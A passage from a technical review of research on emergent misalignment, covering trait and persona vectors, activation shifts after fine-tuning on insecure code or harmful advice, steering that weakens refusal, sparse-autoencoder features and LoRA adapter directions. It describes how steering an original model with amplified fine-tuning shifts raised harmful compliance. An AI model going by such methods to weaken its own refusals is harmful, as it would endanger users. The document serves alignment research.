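The projection of the activation shift onto the evil vector predicts misalignment well, but so does the length of the shift, which doesn't depend on direction. The projection can therefore correlate with behaviour even if the shift has no special relation to the trait. Suppose every training run shifts activations along the same direction u and differs only in the length s of the shift. The projection onto a contrastive vector v is then s · cos(u, v), where the cosine is the same for every run. Multiplying all the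 values by a positive constant doesn't change a correlation, so the projection correlates with misalignment exactly as well as s does, whether the cosine is 0.9 or 0.05.

A correlation across models or checkpoints shows that the projection is useful for prediction in similar training runs, but not that most of the shift lies along the trait vector or that movement along it causes the behaviour. To establish how much of the shift lies along the vector, researchers need the cosine between the two. To test causation, they could remove the shift's component along the vector and check whether the behaviour disappears.

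The predictor's accuracy depended on which directions it used. When Nghiem and colleagues replaced the seven trait vectors with random directions, the predictor missed 43.9 per cent of dangerous checkpoints. With vectors for unrelated traits such as formality and humour, it missed 36.9 per cent. The seven trait vectors, extracted from the original model, therefore contain information about misalignment that most other directions lack. But the predictor also depended on being fitted to similar training data. When it was fitted without harmful advice or reckless sports advice, it missed 68 per cent of dangerous checkpoints from the advice datasets.

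### Shifts shared with harmless training

Much of the movement along trait vectors also occurs in harmless fine-tuning. Nghiem and colleagues treated the seven projections as coordinates and found that one axis accounted for 78.6 per cent of the variation between runs. Movement along it mainly meant less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. With random shifts of the same sizes, one axis would rarely account for more than about 55 per cent, so overlap between the trait vectors alone doesn't explain the axis. But in Llama and Gemma, training on school mathematics moved the models along this axis in almost exactly the same direction as training on harmful medical advice, and differed only in how far it moved them.

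Nghiem and colleagues confirmed in a matched experiment that a large shift need not be harmful. They trained separate models on dangerous advice about extreme sports and on safe answers to the same questions. Dangerous training produced misaligned answers 7.4 to 26.4 per cent of the time, and safe training at most 0.46 per cent. Yet in Llama and Qwen, the shift in the seven coordinates after safe training was 72 and 65 per cent as large as after dangerous training.

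One possible reason is that fine-tuning partly undoes earlier chat training. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) used both prompts and training to strengthen 24 traits in several models, and measured how the other traits changed. Some behaviour changed whichever trait they targeted, and in Qwen3.5-9B these common changes moved the model towards its base version. Training for cooperation made models comply more often with harmful requests. A shift away from harmlessness may therefore partly reflect further training of any kind. Subtracting the shift of a model trained on harmless answers to the same prompts would remove much of this common part before the remaining shift is compared with a contrastive vector.

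### Steering the original model with the shift

Steering tests whether a shift can cause the behaviour as well as predict it. Vectors trained on one example can produce emergent misalignment, and Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked whether an average activation shift can do the same in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned six models on 6,000 examples of insecure code with LoRA adapters of rank 32 or 64. They then ran the original and fine-tuned versions on the same 6,000 prompts, without replies, and used the average difference in activations at each layer as that layer's steering vector.

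Cao and colleagues multiplied the vectors by 3 and added them to the original model at two to four neighbouring layers while it processed the prompt and the first few tokens of its reply. The table shows how often each version gave coherent, harmful answers to harmful requests from two benchmarks. The first number in each cell is for StrongREJECT and the second is for HEx-PHI.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original plus shift |
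|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% / 0.3% | 11.5% / 21.7% | 18.2% / 27.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% / 0.0% | 13.4% / 26.3% | 19.8% / 39.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% / 0.0% | 19.8% / 28.7% | 23.3% / 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1.6% / 4.3% | 21.7% / 32.7% | 57.5% / 62.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.9% / 2.7% | 1.9% / 6.7% | 11.2% / 15.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2% / 4.3% | 0.6% / 8.0% | 20.5% / 34.0% |

Steering produced more harmful answers than fine-tuning in every model, so the shift contains something that can weaken refusal. But the vectors moved the activations much further than fine-tuning did. A layer's shift already includes what earlier layers pass on, so adding vectors at several layers applies much of the same change repeatedly. If neighbouring layers have similar shifts and pass them on unchanged, adding three times the shift at each of four layers moves the activations about twelve times as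 far as fine-tuning did.

In a separate test on layers 0 to 15 of Qwen3.5-27B, the average shift on prompts had almost no effect at its original length (a strength of 1), with only 0.3 per cent of StrongREJECT replies both coherent and harmful. That share rose to 37.4 per cent at a strength of 2.5, then fell to 12.8 per cent at 3, where only a fifth of all replies were still coherent. Fine-tuning alone gave 19.8 per cent, so the average shift at these layers doesn't explain the fine-tuned model's behaviour by itself. Changes in later layers, in the replies or in how the shift varies between prompts could account for the rest.

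A steered model can behave differently from the fine-tuned one, most clearly in Gemma and Llama. Fine-tuning slightly reduced their harmful answers on StrongREJECT, but adding the amplified shift to the original models increased them to 11.2 per cent for Gemma and 20.5 per cent for Llama. When steering works at high strength, it shows that the original model responds to the vector, but not that the fine-tuned model uses it in the same way.

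The opposite happened with secure code. Qwen3.5-27B fine-tuned on secure code gave harmful answers to 9.9 and 15.0 per cent of the requests, while steering the original model with the activation shift from that fine-tuning produced none. This control suggests that not every shift from training on code weakens refusal. But Cao and colleagues didn't rescale the secure-code vectors to match the insecure-code ones, so the secure-code vectors may have been too short to have an effect. All 313 StrongREJECT replies stayed coherent, as one would expect if the steering was weak.

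The benchmarks also measure only compliance with harmful requests. Emergent misalignment is broader, and its more surprising feature is that the model gives harmful answers to innocent questions. A vector that only suppresses refusal could score well on these benchmarks without making the model malicious in ordinary conversation.

### A vector from the main components of the shift

Cao and colleagues also tested whether a few directions account for the effect. At each layer, they subtracted the average shift from each prompt's shift and found the principal components of what remained. They combined the first k components, giving more weight to those that explained more variation, and rescaled the result to the length of the average shift.

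At layers 22 to 25 of Qwen3.5-27B, the vector for k = 1 produced no harmful answers on StrongREJECT. The rate of harmful answers was 3.8 per cent for k = 2, 8.6 per cent for k = 5 and 13.4 per cent for k = 10, and it did not rise further at k = 15. The average shift produced a higher rate at the same layers and strength, but Cao and colleagues report that rate as both 23.3 and 33.5 per cent. The discrepancy is larger than steering's advantage over fine-tuning in this model.

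They interpret the levelling off as evidence of an approximately low-rank structure. However, these components describe how the shift varies between prompts, which can be unrelated to its average. The first component, which captures the most variation, doesn't produce the behaviour when added alone. For any k, the method adds only one vector at each layer.

The rise with k may simply reflect the combined vector becoming more similar to the average shift. If all components had equal weight and each had a cosine of 0.2 with the average shift, the combined vector would have a cosine of 0.2√k, or 0.2 for one component and 0.63 for ten. Projecting the average shift onto the first k components would test the low-rank claim more directly.

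### Whether the contrastive vector still works after fine-tuning

Comparing a shift with a vector from the original model is useful only if that vector still represents the same concept after training. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested this for honesty in Llama-3.3-70B. Fine-tuning on risky financial advice raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent and lowered an honesty score from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. Steering the fine-tuned model with an honesty vector from the original model reduced misalignment and raised the honesty score above its original level. The paper concludes that fine-tuning had not rotated the honesty direction.

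The result supports only the weaker conclusion that the old vector still overlaps with something the fine-tuned model uses. With a single linear readout, a steering push 1.4 times as strong would make up for a 45-degree rotation. The cosine between the old honesty vector and a new one extracted from the fine-tuned model would show how far the direction had moved.

### Similar shifts from dissimilar written directions

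Agreement between shifts and contrastive vectors is compatible with the near-zero cosines that Hsu and colleagues found between adapters and probes. Later layers can turn an unrelated written direction into a familiar one, as in the example with b = (0, 0, 1). Small overlaps can also add up when every layer has an adapter. Suppose n adapters write vectors of equal length, each with cosine c to the same contrastive vector, and their remaining parts are perpendicular to one another. If later layers pass these vectors on unchanged, their sum has a cosine with the contrastive vector of

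c√n / √(1 + (n − 1)c²).

Across the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B, a cosine of 0.05 in each layer gives 0.26 for the sum, and a cosine of 0.02 gives 0.11, if all the overlaps have the same sign. Hsu and colleagues report absolute cosines, which don't show the signs, so the overlaps could also cancel. Even with matching signs, accumulation alone would produce only modest agreement, and a cosine near 1 would require later layers to transform what the adapters write.

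The experiments on trait vectors fit this account but don't establish it. Nghiem and colleagues put their adapters on the query and value matrices, so no single output direction describes what training added to the residual stream. They still found consistent movement along the trait vectors. In the seven trait coordinates, the cosine between the shifts from LoRA and full fine-tuning was at least 0.91 in every dangerous run on the three test datasets. But two random directions in seven dimensions have an average absolute cosine of 0.31, and harmless training produces some of the same movement. The seven coordinates also exclude movement perpendicular to the trait vectors, so the complete shifts could differ much more.

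For a direct test, an experimenter could train a rank-one adapter in a single layer, give the original and fine-tuned models identical prompts, and compare the shift in activations with a contrastive vector, both where the adapter writes and at every later layer. A second adapter, trained on harmless replies to the same prompts, would serve as a control. If the shift matched the vector more closely in later layers only for the harmful adapter, the model would probably be converting an unfamiliar direction into one it already uses for that behaviour. The experimenter could then remove the contrastive component at those later layers to test whether the behaviour depends on it.

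## Adapter directions and sparse-autoencoder features

An experimenter has to know which behaviour to look for before building a contrastive vector. A sparse autoencoder learns thousands of directions without labels, so it could help identify what an adapter has learned even if nobody suspected it. Three related studies from 2025 examine which features become more active after fine-tuning, when rank-one adapters activate, and what an adapter learns if it can act only through features. None of them reports the obvious measurement, which is the cosine between a rank-one adapter's output direction and a feature for the same behaviour.

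### Three ways to look up a direction

A sparse autoencoder computes its coefficients with an encoder, f(h) = σ(W_enc h + c), where c is a bias and σ sets low values to zero. Researchers can compare an adapter's output direction b with this dictionary in three ways:

- They can compute the cosine between b and every decoder vector dᵢ.
- They can pass b through the encoder as if it were an activation and see which coefficients are large.
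- They can run the model with the adapter off and on, encode the activations both times, and subtract the coefficients.

The cosine compares b with decoder vectors because the adapter writes b to the stream. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains that decoder weights represent what a feature contributes to the reconstruction, while encoder weights must also limit interference between overlapping features. If the reading vector a has the same dimension as the stream, the natural comparison is with an encoder vector.

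Ranking features by how much their coefficients change when the adapter is switched on can give different results from ranking them by cosine. At the layer where the adapter writes, the coefficient of a feature that is active both with and without the adapter changes by (aᵀx)(wᵢᵀb), where wᵢ is the feature's encoder vector. A feature that stays below its threshold in both cases doesn't change, however closely dᵢ aligns with b. At later layers, the coefficients also depend on how the network responds to the adapter.

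All three methods depend on the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features and found that 657 features in the larger one had no close match in the smaller one. An adapter's direction could also lack a match just because the dictionary is too small. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that decoder vectors mix several underlying features when the autoencoder uses too many or too few features at a time. If a decoder vector mixes two perpendicular features equally, its cosine with an adapter direction that exactly matches one of them is only 0.71.

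### How high the best match is by luck

The chance level for a single pair of vectors is too low a standard for the best match in a dictionary. Let p(t) be the probability that a random direction has an absolute cosine above t with one given feature. The probability that it exceeds t with at least one of m features is at most m · p(t). To keep this below 5 per cent, we choose t so that

p(t) = 0.05 / m.

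The cosine is approximately normal with standard deviation 1/√d, so the threshold is z/√d, where a standard normal variable exceeds z in absolute value with probability 0.05/m. The table uses d = 3,584, the width of Gemma 2 9B.

| Features searched | Typical best match by luck | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.011 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 0.031 | 0.047 |
| 16,384 | 0.068 | 0.078 |
| 2.1 million | 0.085 | 0.093 |

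The typical values assume independent features, but the threshold holds for any arrangement of features. *Rank-Extreme Association of Gaussian Vectors and Low-Rank Detection* (2013) gives a quick estimate that also holds for any arrangement. The best match between a random direction and m features in d dimensions should be no higher than about √(1 − m^(−2/(d−1))), or 0.074 for 16,384 features.

An experimenter who picks one refusal feature by its label before computing any cosines can use the threshold in the first row. The higher threshold applies if they search the whole dictionary and interpret the best match afterwards. Even a match that passes the threshold may be tiny, since a cosine of 0.08 accounts for only 0.6 per cent of the direction's squared length. Here too, adapters for other behaviours are a stricter control than random directions.

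*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) trained LoRA adapters of ranks 4 to 32 on Gemma 2 9B's attention matrices, then trained new autoencoders on the resulting activation shifts. For each new feature, it found the highest cosine similarity with any of the 16,384 features in Gemma Scope, a public set of autoencoders for the original model. The median of these was about 0.066, which the paper compares with a chance level of zero. But the chance level should also be 0.066, because that is the median for the best of 16,384 random matches when only positive cosines are counted, as in the paper.

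The typical new feature was therefore no closer to the original dictionary than a random vector, perhaps because training had barely moved it from its random starting value. But 0.2 to 0.6 per cent of the new features, or roughly 40 to 100 per autoencoder, had a match of at least 0.3, which would almost never happen by chance, so the adapters' shifts and the original dictionary have something in common.

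The study also reports an average angle of 74 degrees between 256-dimensional subspaces of the two dictionaries as evidence of separation. Two random subspaces of that size would average about 77 degrees.

### Why the encoder misleads

In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) tested the encoder on mean-difference vectors. Their main example was a vector for corrigibility, built from 340 pairs of prompts at layer 14 of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. For comparison, they encoded a vector of zeros, which contains nothing to decompose. Four of the five most active features were the same for both vectors, and the largest coefficient was 95.0 for the steering vector and 89.1 for the zero vector.

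The cause is the encoder's bias c. A steering vector is much shorter than a normal activation, so W_enc v is small and c determines most of the output. Lengthening the vector doesn't solve this, because activations also contain a default component, whatever the text. For feature 4888, the most active one, this component is strongly negative, and a bias of 86.2 normally cancels it. Taking a mean difference removes the default component, and scaling can't restore it. An adapter's b has the same problem because the adapter adds it to an activation that already contains the default component.

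The encoder also can't represent subtracting a feature's direction, because its coefficients are never negative. Of the features active on either kind of corrigibility prompt, 51.2 per cent were more active on the negative prompts, so a correct decomposition would give them negative coefficients. The encoder sets these coefficients to zero and may activate an unrelated feature instead. For example, feature 14004 was active mainly on negative prompts. Its direction has a cosine similarity of −0.82 with that of feature 3517, which rarely activated on either kind of prompt. Subtracting 14004's direction is therefore similar to adding 3517's, and the encoder activated 3517.

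These problems can make an adapter's changes look less like the model's existing features than they are. When Gemma Scope reconstructed the activation shifts in Prasanth K's study, the error was 1.13 to 2.46 times the length of the shift, so an output of zero would have been more accurate. The paper concludes that tools built for the original model may miss what adapters do. But the missing default component could cause such errors even if the shift consisted entirely of existing features. The errors were largest at layer 5, where the shifts were shortest, as expected if the bias caused most of the error.

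### What researchers have tried instead

Mayne and colleagues describe two methods that keep the dictionary but replace the encoder. Gradient pursuit searches for a small set of features whose weighted sum is close to the vector, and sparse task-vector fine-tuning starts from the encoder's coefficients and optimises them. Both avoid the bias problem but still need a way to handle negative coefficients. If two features point in nearly opposite directions, adding one fits almost as well as subtracting the other, but the two choices suggest different interpretations.

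Mayne and colleagues propose encoding the positive and negative prompts separately, then subtracting the coefficients. The encoder then receives only ordinary activations, and the differences can be negative. Later steering methods work this way, selecting features whose coefficients differ between the two sets of prompts and building a steering vector from them, as *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) describes. The equivalent for an adapter is to encode activations with the adapter off and on, then subtract the coefficients, though an adapter that shifts activations a lot could still produce ones unlike those the autoencoder was trained on.

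*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) instead trains a sparse autoencoder on steering vectors. The autoencoder has no decoder bias and doesn't subtract the average from the data, so every reconstruction is a sum of learned directions with non-negative coefficients. One could train an autoencoder on the output directions of many adapters in the same way. But the learned directions would need interpreting from scratch, and they wouldn't show whether the adapters use features of the original model.

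*Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) instead predicts a vector's effects, using a linear map fitted from the added vector to the feature changes it causes. Applied to b, such a map would predict the result of switching on an adapter that writes b at a constant strength. For all nine steering goals in the paper, inverting the map to get a steering vector worked worse than using the map's column for the target feature. For steering towards London, the inverted map's vector scored 0.07 and the column scored 0.54.

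### Features that rise after fine-tuning

Comparing features before and after training worked well in OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice in eight domains, with about 6,000 examples per dataset. Their autoencoder had 2.1 million features and was trained on activations from the middle layer of the base model, before any chat training. Comparing features doesn't require naming a trait in advance, as persona vectors do, but the researchers did need prompts that brought out the misalignment.

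They measured each feature's average coefficient on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 features that rose most across nine misaligned models. They then added each feature's decoder vector to the original GPT-4o at the same strength. For the 40 features that produced the most misalignment, they searched for the highest strength that kept incoherent answers to 10 per cent or less. This left ten features that strongly controlled misalignment. Subtracting these features from the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment.

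The strongest feature ranked tenth by increase in activation. The OpenAI researchers call it the "toxic persona" feature because it responds to quotes from morally questionable characters and to jailbreak prompts that assign the model a persona. The increase in its activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in their main comparison. Its activation also rose when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, although the misalignment score was still zero.

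The OpenAI researchers also tested the toxic persona feature's connection to training more directly, by steering the original model with it and measuring the loss on the fine-tuning data. The loss fell on every bad-advice dataset and rose on almost every good-advice one. If d is the feature's decoder vector, a small push along d lowers the loss only if mean(r_t)ᵀd is positive. Gradient descent on a constant vector at that layer would then start with a positive component along d. This explains why training might activate the feature, but the component could be small. The experiment measured the effect of a fixed direction, so it doesn't show how closely the direction that training finds would align with d.

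A trained direction might also combine several features. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. No fine-tuned model had the same pattern of misbehaviour as any single feature. If an adapter added an equal mixture of ten perpendicular features, its cosine with each would be 0.32. The study includes cosines between pairs of features and between features and the model's token vectors, but not between features and adapter directions.

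The steering test covered only features that rose, so it can't show how many of the others would also produce misalignment. Features that fell may matter too. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the approach on four open-weight models and found that fine-tuning also suppressed features for safety and for the assistant's identity. Steering with single features raised misalignment in aligned models to as much as 62 per cent and lowered it in misaligned models almost to their original rates.

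### When rank-one adapters activate

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, studied rank-one adapters but focused on the number aᵀx rather than on b. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. Each of the seven weight matrices in every layer had its own adapter, 448 in total.

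| Benchmark | Original model | Rank-one adapters | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| MATH500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% |

The adapters recovered 73 to 90 per cent of the gain from full fine-tuning. To find out what activates each one, Ward and colleagues collected the tokens on which its aᵀx was highest and had a language model describe what they had in common. One adapter activated consistently on the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write before reconsidering a step. The language model classified 22 per cent of the adapters as responding to a single clear concept, roughly the same rate as for ordinary MLP units.

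They then trained a sparse autoencoder on all 448 activations together. It found about 2,000 features, 62 per cent of which the language model rated as clear. These features are patterns in the adapters' strengths and have 448 coordinates, so they can't be compared with residual-stream features by cosine similarity.

Only 128 of the adapters, those on the output matrices of attention and the MLP, write directly to the residual stream. Their b vectors could be compared with an ordinary sparse-autoencoder dictionary, but Ward and colleagues don't do this. Removing a single adapter had the largest effect, on average, when the adapter was on an MLP gate matrix. Those adapters write to the MLP's inner layer, so a search limited to the residual stream would miss the adapters that seem to matter most.

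Steering with the adapters' directions gave inconclusive results. It usually needed more than 50 times the normal activation strength to have a noticeable effect, and the model then tended to backtrack and write "Wait". An adapter can thus activate on a recognisable concept even if steering with its direction alone does not control that concept.

### An adapter that acts only through features

*The Anatomy of Alignment* avoids the matching problem by making the adapter write in the dictionary's terms. At one layer, its adapter reads the activation h and computes a coefficient vᵢ(h) for every feature, giving

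h′ = h + v₁(h)d₁ + v₂(h)d₂ + …

The coefficients can be negative, so the adapter can suppress features as well as strengthen them. A penalty keeps most coefficients at zero. Without it, the adapter could produce almost any direction by combining enough features, because the dictionary has more features than dimensions. The adapter used an average of 95 features per token in Gemma 2 2B and 58 in Gemma 2 9B.

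*Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) initializes LoRA's output matrix B with safety-related directions from a sparse autoencoder. A high cosine similarity between B and those directions after training would therefore partly reflect the initialization.

*The Anatomy of Alignment* trained an adapter on pairs of replies, where people or models had preferred one reply to the other. A language model sorted the features into categories, including style (such as punctuation and formatting) and alignment (such as honesty and safety). The researchers then switched off the adapter's changes to each category. The table shows the preference loss, where lower is better.

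| Condition | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| With the adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment features switched off | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style features switched off | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| New adapter trained without style features | 3.90 | 2.62 |

Switching off the style features undid 58 per cent of the improvement in the 2B model and 21 per cent in the 9B model, compared with 1 and 6 per cent for the alignment features. A contrastive vector for honesty would probably not have revealed the role of style, even though preference training is meant to encourage honesty. The labels are only moderately reliable, but style still mattered more under the paper's pessimistic assumptions about labelling errors.

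The adapter lowered the loss but made the 9B model's replies much worse. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended answers, fell from 34.7 to 0.2 per cent, and its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 75.7 per cent to zero. The features therefore show how this adapter lowered the loss, but an adapter that kept the model coherent might use different ones.

The last row of the table also shows that an adapter can depend on features it could have been trained without. Switching off style features in the finished 9B adapter raised the loss to 3.21, but an adapter trained without them reached 2.62, close to the original 2.46. In the 2B model, training a new adapter without them reversed only about half of the increase in loss. So even when researchers can read an adapter's features directly and show that it relies on them, another adapter may reach nearly the same loss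 using different features.
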